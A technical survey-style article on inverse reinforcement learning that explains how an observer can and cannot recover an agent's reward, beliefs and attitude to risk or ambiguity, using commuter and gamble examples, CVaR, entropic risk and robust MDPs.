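# Inferring Rewards and Attitudes to Uncertainty from Behaviour: Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Agents

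## What an observer of behaviour tries to recover

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a driver, a shopper, a doctor choosing treatments or a machine. The observer represents what the agent wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and looks for the function that best explains the behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggested using IRL to teach a machine a skill by example and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

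Most IRL methods assume that the agent cares only about expected reward, the average over everything that might happen, but people often care about more than the average. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) had ten people play a driving game in which they followed an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. The players' driving styles ranged from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral. A cautious driver in such a game could leave the same gap because they dislike being close to another car, because they overrate the chance that the car ahead will brake, or because they judge that chance correctly but give a crash more weight than an average would.

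Methods for risk-sensitive and robust agents are meant to recover both an agent's reward and its attitude to uncertainty. But even when an agent simply maximises expected reward and knows all the probabilities, its behaviour reveals only part of its reward.

### The standard model

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, and the return is the total discounted reward along it:

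$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t).$$

A risk-neutral agent picks the policy with the highest expected return. Reinforcement learning finds this policy from a given reward function $r$. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer has to infer $r$ by watching a demonstrator. The observer knows the states and actions, and usually also the transition probabilities and the discount factor.

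Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer can recover the policy by counting if the demonstrator keeps returning to every state, because the share of visits to $s$ on which it chose $a$ converges to $\pi(a\mid s)$. The harder question, which is separate from how much data the observer needs, is what remains undetermined once the observer knows the policy perfectly.

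A perfectly optimal demonstrator is a poor starting point for answering it. Such an agent generally needs only one action per state, so the observer learns which action came out on top and nothing about the margin. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every action optimal, and therefore fits any behaviour at all. Real people in the same situation also do different things on different days. Much of the literature therefore uses a softmax rule, under which better actions are likelier but every action keeps some probability:

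$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(s,a')/\lambda\big)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and carrying on in the same noisy way afterwards. It solves the soft Bellman equation

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_{a}\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big).$$

This equation replaces the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equation with the log of a sum of exponentials, which is a smoothed maximum. $\lambda$ sets how noisy the agent's choices are. With $\lambda=1$ and two actions whose values differ by 1, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time; if they differ by 3, it does so 95% of the time. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the agent's behaviour approaches that of the strict optimiser.

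Econometricians reached these equations independently through dynamic discrete choice, which arose in the 1980s, more than a decade before IRL. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, August 2026) surveys and compares the two literatures. In dynamic discrete choice, the agent always takes the best action, and the noise comes from a private shock to each action's reward that the agent sees and the observer does not. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, averaging over them gives exactly the softmax rule and the soft Bellman equation. In the IRL tradition, the agent instead earns a bonus for entropy, that is, for spreading its choices.

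Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with matching scales the two models imply the same $Q$, the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories. So no amount of such data can distinguish a person who randomises on purpose from one who reacts to things the observer cannot see. This ambiguity does less harm than some others, because both models use the same reward.

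### What the choice probabilities leave open

Taking logarithms of the softmax rule shows what an observer gets from a known policy:

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a').$$

The observer learns only the differences between action values within one state, not the level of $Q$ in that state. $Q$ also combines the immediate reward with everything the agent expects later. When an agent heads for a particular state, the observer therefore can't tell from these differences whether it is rewarded on the way there or once it arrives.

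The freedom this leaves has a precise form. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s').$$

The literature, following Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), calls this potential-based reward shaping. Their paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that it preserves optimal policies. Each step adds $\Phi$ of the current state to the reward and subtracts the expected discounted $\Phi$ of the next state. Over a whole trajectory these terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $\Phi$ of the starting state, which the agent's choices cannot affect.

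Replacing $r$ with $r'$ also leaves the softmax agent's behaviour unchanged, as Kang shows in a short proof. The proof takes $Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)$ as the new action values. Adding the same number to every action value in a state raises the smoothed maximum $V$ by that number, so the future term in the soft Bellman equation gains a discounted $\Phi(s')$. This gain cancels the amount subtracted in $r'$, so the equation holds. Since every action value in a state gains the same $\Phi(s)$, the differences between them stay the same, and so do the choice probabilities.

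Cao and colleagues confirm the size of the gap by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities in each state have to add up to one. That leaves $n$ free numbers, one per state. In a small problem with 10 states and 4 actions, the observer has 30 facts for 40 unknowns. They also prove that shaping accounts for the whole gap when transitions, discount factor and noise level are known: for any function $v$ of the state there is exactly one reward,

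$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

that produces the observed policy and makes $v$ the agent's value function. Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives $r=\lambda\log\pi$. This reward describes an agent to whom all futures are worth the same, and it fits the data of the most far-sighted planner perfectly. If the observer does not know $\lambda$ either, the scale goes too, because doubling both the reward and $\lambda$ changes no choice probability.

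Behaviour determines the reward even less if the reward may depend on where an action leads as well as on the action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that a softmax policy then determines the reward only up to shaping and any redistribution of reward among the possible next states that keeps the average for each action the same. For example, an action that gives a reward of 10 or 0 on a coin toss is interchangeable with one that gives 5 either way. A risk-neutral agent values the two equally, but a risk-averse agent responds to the spread between the outcomes. An observer who begins by assuming risk neutrality therefore discards the evidence about the agent's attitude to risk.

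It does not matter that several rewards fit the behaviour if they all lead to the same result in the intended use, such as computing a good policy for the same environment. It can matter when the environment changes, because a shaping term built from the old transition probabilities no longer cancels under new ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards depend on the next state, a learnt reward can fit the original data and still imply any expected payoff wherever the transition probabilities have changed.

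Econometricians usually close the gap by assuming that the reward of one "anchor" action is known in each state, which supplies exactly the $n$ missing numbers. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, whose cost the model takes as given. Kang regards this as a normalisation that rules out no preferences, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both are partly right. For any policy, some reward with the assumed anchor values will reproduce it, so the choice of anchor is harmless in the original environment. But if the assumed values are wrong, forecasts for a changed environment can be wrong too, even when the model fits the observed behaviour well.

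### Known odds and unknown odds

So far we have assumed that the demonstrator knows the true transition probabilities and that the observer knows this. Economists call this assumption rational expectations. Without it, the observer has to separate what the demonstrator expects from what it prefers. Ellsberg (1961) described this problem in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, where he noted that a person's choices between gambles reflect both. The statistician Leonard Savage had shown that if the choices obey certain axioms, an observer who picks the right gambles can infer the person's probabilities separately from their preferences. Ellsberg described choices that violate those axioms.

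Singh and colleagues give a simple example. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 balls, red and black, in unknown proportion. If drawing a red ball pays \$10, most people prefer to draw from the urn with the known mix. They still prefer it if black pays instead. Let $q$ be the probability such a person assigns to drawing red from the unknown urn. Their preference when red pays implies $q<1/2$, and their preference when black pays implies $1-q<1/2$, but no $q$ satisfies both. Assigning a different utility to the \$10 does not remove the contradiction, because the prize is the same in all four bets.

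Ellsberg relied on hypothetical questions, though he cited a nearly identical experiment by the economist John Chipman as strong support. He concluded, importantly for IRL, that when people choose this way, an observer cannot infer meaningful probabilities from their choices.

The 50–50 urn involves only risk, which is uncertainty about outcomes whose probabilities are known, while the unknown urn adds ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. A person who considers anything from 40 to 60 red balls possible in the unknown urn, and judges each bet by its worst case, gives that urn a 40% chance of winning on red and a 40% chance of winning on black. Both are below 50%, so preferring the 50–50 urn for either colour is no longer paradoxical. However, describing what the agent believes now takes a set of probabilities and a rule for using it.

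### Models of the attitude

A hypothetical commuter can illustrate the main models. The back road to work always takes 40 minutes. The motorway takes 30 minutes on nine days out of ten and 90 minutes when it jams, an average of 36. The commuter takes the back road, although a risk-neutral person who wanted only to save time would take the motorway.

Expected utility theory, which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from axioms in the 1940s, explains this by having the agent convert each outcome into a utility $u$ and maximise the average utility, $E[u(G)]$, instead of the average return. If the utility curve flattens out as returns rise, the agent is averse to risk. For costs, the equivalent is a disutility that rises ever more steeply. Suppose the commuter's disutility is the square of the travel time. The motorway's average disutility is then $0.9\times 30^2+0.1\times 90^2=1620$ and the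 back road's is $40^2=1600$, so the commuter narrowly prefers the back road. Singh and colleagues object to the theory as a description of people because experiments contradict it and because it treats known and unknown odds alike, so it cannot account for the urn example. They also cite the economist Matthew Rabin's result that, under this theory, even slight caution over moderate stakes implies absurd caution over large ones.

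Their alternative is the family of coherent risk measures. A risk measure $\rho$ turns an uncertain cost $Z$ into a single number, and it is coherent if it satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity: if $Z\le Z'$ whatever happens, then $\rho(Z)\le\rho(Z')$. A route that is never slower cannot score worse.
- Translation invariance: $\rho(Z+c)=\rho(Z)+c$. A ten-minute walk at the end adds ten to the score.
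- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(bZ)=b\,\rho(Z)$ for $b\ge 0$. Measuring in seconds changes nothing of substance.
- Subadditivity: $\rho(Z+Z')\le\rho(Z)+\rho(Z')$. Combining two uncertain costs never makes them worse than the sum of their separate scores, so spreading risk does not hurt.

These conditions affect behaviour. If that ten-minute walk is added to both routes, the commuter who minds squared time switches to the motorway, which now scores 2440 against 2500 for the back road. A commuter with a coherent risk measure would never switch for this reason.

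The best-known coherent measure is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. At $\alpha=1$ it is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ falls towards zero it approaches the worst case. At $\alpha=0.2$ the commuter averages over the worst fifth of motorway days. Half of these are jams and half are normal, so the average is 60 minutes, far above the back road's 40. This commuter takes the back road for any $\alpha$ below 0.6, so an observer can infer rather little about $\alpha$ from one choice.

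A representation theorem, due to Artzner and colleagues, links these measures to ambiguity. When there are finitely many outcomes, a risk measure is coherent exactly when some closed, convex set $\mathcal{B}$ of probability distributions satisfies

$$\rho(Z)=\max_{q\in\mathcal{B}}E_q[Z].$$

The agent takes the expected cost under the worst distribution in the set, which is called the risk envelope. For CVaR the envelope contains every distribution that inflates no outcome's probability by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.2$ the chance of a jam can rise from 10% to 50%, which gives an average of 60 minutes, the same score as before. So a commuter who knows the odds and dreads bad days makes the same choices as one who cares only about averages but distrusts the odds. Singh and colleagues see this as an advantage because one model covers both risk aversion and ambiguity aversion,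 but it means an observer can't tell from these choices alone which of the two is at work. Similar equivalences hold for many risk measures besides CVaR.

In a robust MDP, an agent that distrusts the odds considers a set of possible transition probabilities, called the uncertainty set, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected return over that set. If the commuter thinks the chance of a jam is between 1 in 20 and 1 in 5, the motorway's longest expected time is $0.8\times 30+0.2\times 90=42$ minutes, so the commuter again chooses the back road.

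In a problem with many steps, finding the worst case can be very hard, so most work assumes rectangularity. In its commonest form this means that the uncertainty set consists of a separate set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ for each state and action, and that the worst case in one place puts no limit on the worst case in another. The agent can then plan one state at a time with a robust Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

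Rectangularity is convenient, but it can make the modelled agent too cautious. Suppose the motorway has two bottlenecks and a single roadworks crew that can be at only one of them. A rectangular agent prepares for roadworks at both. An observer who models the commuter this way may attribute caution to the wrong source, because some of it comes from the shape of the uncertainty set rather than from the commuter.

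### Reward, beliefs and attitude

An observer may therefore want to recover the agent's reward, its beliefs about what its actions lead to, and its attitude to uncertainty. An unusual feature in any of these could explain why a commuter takes the back road. Each row of the table describes a commuter who takes the back road and differs from the risk-neutral time-saver in only one respect. The last column shows how each commuter responds to a trustworthy announcement that the motorway jams on one day in ten.

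| What is unusual about the commuter | Motorway score | Back road score | After the announcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward: enjoys the back road, worth 5 minutes | 36 | 35 | Stays on the back road |
| Beliefs: thinks jams happen one day in five | 42 | 40 | Switches to the motorway |
| Attitude to risk: CVaR at 0.2 | 60 | 40 | Stays on the back road |
| Attitude to risk: minds squared time (square root of the average) | 40.2 | 40 | Stays on the back road |
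| Attitude to ambiguity: worst case between 1 in 20 and 1 in 5 | 42 | 40 | Switches to the motorway |

Beliefs account for most of the unknowns. In the problem with 10 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities alone contain 360 free numbers, compared with 40 for the reward and 30 observed facts. This is why most studies assume rational expectations. Rawat and Rust call that a strong assumption, and they make the same criticism of newer methods that never estimate the transition probabilities, since those methods rely on it implicitly. A study can instead assume the reward and estimate the beliefs. In a study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust describe, Anderson and colleagues set the reward to 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they recovered what servers thought their chances of winning were with each direction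 of serve. They concluded that the players' mistakes came from distorted beliefs.

Whether it is worth separating the agent's reward from its attitude to uncertainty depends on the observer's goal. It may not be worth it for an observer who only wants to imitate the agent in the same surroundings. Someone imitating the commuter, for example, only needs to take the back road. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm that may never find the expert's reward but still performs almost as well as the expert, as measured by that unknown reward.

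Predicting behaviour in new surroundings requires more than copying past behaviour. The announcement splits the five commuters three to two, and an observer who has only copied their behaviour cannot foresee the split. Cao and colleagues connect this to a criticism of economic forecasting that the economist Robert Lucas made in the 1970s. He argued that decision rules change when the environment does, so a pattern fitted to the old rules can fail just when someone needs the forecast. Rawat and Rust describe a simulation by Fu and colleagues in which a four-legged artificial "ant" whose training had amounted to imitation failed completely when the experimenters disabled two of its legs. A reward that Fu and colleagues had inferred separately from the dynamics was enough for the ant to develop a new, crawling gait.

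The most demanding use of inferred preferences is judging what would serve the agent, which economists do routinely. Rawat and Rust recount how Gillingham and colleagues estimated the preferences of Danish car owners, who faced some of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then simulated lower car taxes combined with higher petrol taxes. In the simulation, most citizens were better off, revenue rose and carbon emissions fell. Such a conclusion is only as reliable as the inferred preferences behind it. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) expect that outside very narrow domains nobody will ever fully remove the ambiguity in inferred preferences or the errors in the assumed model of the agent.

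Each commuter in the table needs different help. The one who overestimates the risk of jams loses four minutes a day on average and would want to know. The one who distrusts the odds needs reliable figures. Steering the CVaR commuter onto the motorway to save the same four minutes would leave that person worse off by their own standard, provided that their dread of bad days is part of that standard and not an error they would disown on reflection. Travel records cannot settle which it is, and there are theorems showing that no evidence from behaviour alone could.

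## How different attitudes can produce the same choices

The commuters all took the back road, but by different margins, so an observer who could measure the margins would have begun to tell them apart. A simpler gamble removes that clue. An agent faces a 10% chance of a cost of 10, an average cost of 1, and is indifferent between this gamble and a sure cost of 2. At least five kinds of agent fit:

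- The CVaR agent averages over the worst half of outcomes. That half contains the whole 10% chance of paying 10 and a 40% chance of paying nothing, so the average is $0.1\times 10/0.5=2$.
- The worst-case agent thinks the probability of the bad event could be anything from 0 to 0.2, and plans for 0.2.
- The misinformed agent cares only about the average, but believes that the chance is 20%.
- The sensitive agent also cares only about the average and has the odds right, but minds the bad outcome as much as a sure cost of 20.
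- The entropic agent scores an uncertain cost $Z$ as $\frac{1}{\theta}\log E[\exp(\theta Z)]$, with $\theta$ about 0.15.

Now suppose an agent incurs the cost of 10 when the event does *not* happen, which is 90% of the time. Or suppose the agent still incurs it when the event happens, but the chance of the event rises to 30%. The table gives the sure cost each agent would accept instead. The last column assumes that the worst-case and misinformed agents keep their old views about the odds.

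| Agent | Pays if the event happens (10%) | Pays if it does not (90%) | Pays if the event happens (30%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Worst case over 0 to 0.2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Misinformed, believes 20% | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Sensitive, minds the outcome like a cost of 20 | 2 | 18 | 6 |
| Entropic, $\theta\approx 0.15$ | 2 | 9.5 | 4.8 |

Moving the cost to the other event identifies the misinformed agent, because a false belief that makes one bet look worse makes the opposite bet look better, whereas the CVaR, worst-case and entropic agents are pessimistic about both. The same change identifies the sensitive agent, which would pay more than 10 to avoid the new bet, while no reweighting of 0 and 10 can average more than 10. An observer can also identify the sensitive agent without a gamble, by offering a choice between the bad outcome for certain and a payment of 15, which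 only this agent would make.

The distinction between reward and attitude is not sharp, however. Minimising the entropic score is the same as minimising the average of $\exp(\theta Z)$. A risk-neutral agent who rated costs of 0, 2 and 10 at 1, 1.35 and 4.53 would therefore make the same one-off choices as the entropic agent when these are the possible costs. The observer can attribute those choices to an attitude to risk only by assuming that the agent takes the costs at face value.

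The CVaR and worst-case agents still agree after the cost has moved, and they would also agree if the observer changed the size of the cost. They differ only in the last column, where the CVaR agent scores the gamble at 6 and the worst-case agent scores it at 2.

### Why a risk measure behaves like a worst case

The agreement follows from CVaR's risk envelope. With cost $z_i$ and nominal probability $p_i$ for outcome $i$, the worst case over the envelope is

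$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{q}\Big\{\sum_i q_i z_i\;:\;0\le q_i\le \frac{p_i}{\alpha},\;\;\sum_i q_i=1\Big\}.$$

The expected cost is highest when the costliest outcome gets as much probability as the cap allows, then the next costliest, and so on until the total reaches one. This multiplies the probability of each outcome it reaches by $1/\alpha$ (the last one perhaps by less), so the total reaches one when exactly the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the original probability has been used. The highest expected cost is therefore the average cost over that fraction.

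In the example, the cap on the bad event's probability is $0.1/0.5=0.2$, and the cap on the probability of its absence is 1.8, which never binds. The CVaR agent's risk envelope therefore contains every probability of the event from 0 to 0.2, the same set the worst-case agent guards against. If the nominal probability is 30% instead, the first cap rises to 0.6, and the two agents can choose differently because the CVaR agent's set has changed while the worst-case agent's has not.

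The worst-case agent might instead suspect that the true probability of anything could be up to twice the quoted figure. Its set would then also grow to run from 0 to 0.6, and its choices would again match the CVaR agent's, at these odds and all others. Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, defines a risk-sensitive MDP and a robust MDP as equivalent if they have the same optimal action in every state whatever the parameters. His uncertainty sets scale with the nominal probabilities, so the two agents make the same choices whatever the odds. An observer can therefore detect distrust of the odds only if it is uneven, for example if the agent doubts a forecast but trusts a die. People who prefer the known urn in Ellsberg's problem show this kind of uneven distrust.

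Entropic risk has a similar representation, with a penalty in place of the cap. The penalty is relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i\log(q_i/p_i)$, which is zero when $q=p$ and grows as $q$ moves away from $p$. Define a tilted distribution $q^*_i=p_i\exp(\theta z_i)/E_p[\exp(\theta Z)]$, which shifts probability towards the costly outcomes. Substituting it into the definition of relative entropy gives, for every $q$,

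$$E_q[Z]-\frac1\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\frac1\theta\log E_p[\exp(\theta Z)]-\frac1\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

The last term is never positive and is zero only at $q=q^*$. The left side is therefore largest at the tilted distribution $q^*$, where it equals the entropic score. In the example, $q^*$ gives the bad event a probability of about 33%. The expected cost under $q^*$ is 3.35 and the penalty is 1.35, so the difference is 2.

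The formula printed in Osogami's paper multiplies the penalty by the risk parameter instead of dividing by it. This must be a slip, because it would penalise changes to the probabilities most heavily for the most cautious agents. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) divides by the parameter and generalises the result. It shows that any risk measure satisfying monotonicity, translation invariance and convexity is a worst-case expectation with some penalty on changing the probabilities. A coherent measure such as CVaR is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the envelope and infinite outside it.

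### Fear of a wrong model

Economists arrived at the entropic formula by studying decision makers who distrust their own models. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) describes a decision maker who treats their model of the economy as an approximation and fears that the data come from a nearby model. Relative entropy limits how far away that model may be. Hansen and Sargent's 2016 slides, *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences*, distinguish two ways of imposing the limit. Under constraint preferences, the agent considers only models within a fixed relative entropy of the baseline. Under multiplier preferences, the agent considers any model but adds a penalty proportional to its relative entropy, and the formula above shows that this agent is the entropic agent.

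So $\theta$ can be read as a measure of either risk aversion or distrust of the model. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, treat penalised problems of this kind as special cases of variational preferences, a family that economists had derived from axioms about ambiguity.

A sixth agent in the example has constraint preferences. It guards against every probability within a relative entropy of 0.044 of the nominal 10%, a range from about 2.4% to 20%, and also scores the gamble at 2. When the cost moves to the other event, this agent's score is 9.8, compared with 9.5 for the entropic agent and 10 for the CVaR agent, and these differences are too small for most data sets on real people to detect.

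In problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, an ordinary planner can first optimise as though the future were known and then fill in forecasts. According to Hansen and Sargent's *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, a concern that the model is wrong changes only the forecasts. A lecture in QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* describes the altered forecasts as coming from a distribution that the decision maker deliberately tilts against himself. To an observer, this agent looks much like one who simply has pessimistic beliefs about the future. But the tilt depends on what the agent stands to lose, so unlike a mistaken belief, it changes direction when the stakes do.

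### Changing the stakes

Doubling the cost from 10 to 20 doubles the score of any agent with a coherent risk measure, from 2 to 4, but raises the entropic agent's score to 7.2. In *RASR*, Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) count the entropic measure's dependence on scale among its drawbacks because it makes a given $\theta$ hard to interpret. They also give the rule that multiplying every cost by $c$ has the same effect as multiplying both $\theta$ and the final score by $c$. An observer therefore can't interpret a $\theta$ of 0.15 without knowing the units of cost. If the observer must also infer the scale of the reward, a larger scale with a smaller $\theta$ can explain the same choices.

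If the scale of the costs is fixed, a coherent measure can imitate the entropic agent closely. Osogami extends his equivalence to weighted averages of CVaR at different levels, which are also coherent. An agent who gives equal weight to the ordinary average and to CVaR at one third scores the original gamble at $(1+3)/2=2$ and the reversed one at $(9+10)/2=9.5$, so an observer could not tell it from the entropic agent on those two bets. If the costs in the original gamble are doubled, this agent scores it at 4 and the entropic agent scores it at 7.2.

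For small $\theta$, the entropic score is roughly the mean cost plus $\theta/2$ times the variance. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) gives this expansion for rewards. In the example, the approximation gives $1+0.0755\times 9\approx 1.7$, noticeably below the exact score of 2, because it ignores the skew of a gamble with one rare, large cost. If an agent faces only small, roughly symmetrical risks, an observer will struggle to distinguish an entropic attitude from a plain dislike of variance.

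### One risk in two stages

When a decision has several steps, the observer also has to know whether the agent scores the total cost or each stage. Suppose the same 10% chance of a cost of 10 resolves in two stages, starting with a fair coin toss. Heads leads to no cost, and tails leads to a 20% chance of a cost of 10. An agent who applies CVaR at 0.5 to the total cost still scores this at 2, because the total has the same distribution as before. An agent who applies it at each stage works backwards from the last one. After tails, the score is $0.2\times10/0.5=4$. Tails is the worst half of the coin toss, so the score before the toss is also 4.

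In worst-case terms, an imaginary opponent who may double probabilities at every stage can make tails certain and then raise the chance of the cost from 20% to 40%. Osogami proves that scoring by CVaR at each step is equivalent to a robust MDP with a rectangular set of this kind. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proves the counterpart for the total cost over a finite number of steps. There, the factors by which the opponent inflates the transition probabilities along the whole trajectory may not multiply to more than $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.5$ it can double the chance of tails or the chance of the cost, but not both. Over ten stages, an opponent who may double probabilities at every stage could make an unlikely path up to 1,024 times as likely, while one limited over the whole trajectory could only double the path's probability.

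An observer who fits the wrong version will therefore misjudge how cautious the agent is. If the agent scores each stage but the observer assumes it scores the total, a series of mild precautions will look like extreme risk aversion.

Scoring each step is still popular because it keeps planning simple. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, derive a Bellman equation for this method and show that the agent needs only the current state to choose well. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, object that the method usually approximates the risk of the total cost poorly, and that it can give different scores to two plans with the same distribution of total cost, as in the coin example.

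An offer of insurance helps to distinguish the two agents. After tails, the agent can pay 3 to cancel the remaining risk. The agent who scores each stage buys the insurance, since 3 is less than 4. The agent who scores the total prefers a plan without insurance, because planning to buy after tails means a 50% chance of paying 3, which scores 3, while going without scores 2. But if this agent applies CVaR at 0.5 afresh after seeing tails, the remaining risk scores 4, so the agent now prefers to buy. Refusing insurance after tails therefore suggests that the agent scored the total and kept to the plan. Buying it fits both an agent who scores each stage and one who scored the total but reconsidered after tails.

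To keep to such a plan, the agent has to track something about the past, such as the cost so far, as well as the current state. An observer who records only the current state will see the agent act differently in what looks like the same situation, and may treat the variation as noise.

The entropic agent has no such conflict, because scoring the second stage and then the first gives the same answer as scoring the total. Splitting the gamble therefore leaves its score at 2. The 2022 paper by Hau and colleagues cites a proof that, apart from the limiting cases of the plain average and the strict worst case, no other convex risk measure that depends only on the distribution of outcomes has this consistency.

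Discounting makes an agent less risk-averse about later costs, because it shrinks those costs and the entropic score depends on their scale. Hau and colleagues show that the effective risk parameter $t$ steps ahead is $\theta\gamma^t$, so the best policy changes over time even when the environment does not. With $\gamma=0.9$, the agent would accept a sure cost of 2 to avoid the gamble today, but would plan to accept only about 1.3 to avoid the same gamble ten steps from now. An observer who assumes a constant attitude to risk could mistake this decline in risk aversion for a reward that changes with time.

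### When the agent's own choices are random

A demonstrator who follows the softmax rule chooses at random, and the one-step example doesn't show whether the agent counts that randomness as a risk. Suppose the CVaR agent, indifferent between the gamble and the sure cost of 2, tosses a coin to decide. If the agent scores the resulting mixture as a whole, there is a 5% chance of a cost of 10, a 50% chance of a cost of 2 and a 45% chance of no cost. The worst half of these outcomes averages 2.8, so the agent considers the coin toss worse than either option alone, each of which it scores at 2.

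The imaginary opponent is now distorting the agent's own coin, so what the opponent can do depends on the agent's policy. Zhang and colleagues report that in most earlier equivalence results for MDPs, the uncertainty set also changes with the policy, whereas in a standard robust MDP it is fixed. They instead score each action separately and then take an ordinary average over the agent's choice of action, which gives 2 for the coin toss. With that definition, they prove that the risk-sensitive agent and the penalised robust agent assign the same value to every state and action. A softmax rule based on those values would give both agents the same choice probabilities, so even the pattern of their mistakes would not distinguish them.

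A worst-case model likewise has to specify what the opponent sees. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) gives an example in which the agent picks a number between 0 and 1, the opponent sets the odds of a hidden 0 or 1, and the agent earns the squared distance between the two numbers. If the opponent sees the agent's number first, the agent's best choice is 1/2, which earns 1/4. If the opponent knows only the probabilities the agent uses to pick, the agent can toss a coin between 0 and 1 and earn 1/2 on average. The agent behaves differently in the two cases even though the uncertainty set is the same.

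### An equivalence that failed

Chow and colleagues also proposed a method for computing the best policy for an agent who scores the total by CVaR. The method tracks a running risk level instead of the running cost, and many later papers adopted it. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the method can give the wrong answer no matter how finely one divides the risk levels.

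Their counterexample uses rewards, so higher scores are better. A fair coin flip puts the agent in one of two states. In one, it receives 10. In the other, it chooses between 0 for sure and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 with probability 0.4. At $\alpha=0.5$, planning to take the sure 0 scores 0 and planning to gamble scores −14. The method returns 4, which no policy achieves.

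The error arises because the method lets the agent choose its action after seeing the worst-case reweighting of the probabilities, when the agent actually has to commit to a plan first. For a fixed policy, the order does not matter and the underlying decomposition is correct. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) construct an MDP in which no single policy based on the state and the running risk level is optimal for every starting risk level.

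This matters for inference because an observer estimating $\alpha$ must predict what an agent with each candidate $\alpha$ would do. With the faulty method, some of those predictions describe behaviour that no agent with that $\alpha$ would show. The observer can avoid the problem by tracking the accumulated cost, which Hau and colleagues confirm is still sound, and by solving separately for each $\alpha$, though this takes more computation.

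### Which distinctions the data can support

Records from a single environment with fixed odds and stakes can at best show which probabilities the agent seems to guard against, so researchers who rely on them should not claim to have distinguished dislike of risk from distrust of the odds. To distinguish the two, an observer needs situations in which the odds differ and the agent knows it, or in which the agent has more reason to trust some odds than others. Distinguishing pessimism from a mistaken belief requires cases in which the same event is sometimes bad and sometimes good for the agent. Choosing between an entropic and a coherent model requires stakes of different sizes, and choosing between step-by-step and total scoring requires risks that resolve at different speeds. Often the observer can't arrange any of this and has to rely on whatever variation is in the records.

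We also learn less about an agent's attitude from its actions than from the indifference in the example, just as the commuter's choice of road fitted a wide range of $\alpha$. Marthe and colleagues prove a similar result for larger problems with a finite horizon, where only finitely many policies are ever optimal for an entropic agent, and each is optimal over whole intervals of the risk parameter. So even if we know the reward and an optimal policy exactly, a range of attitudes remains possible.

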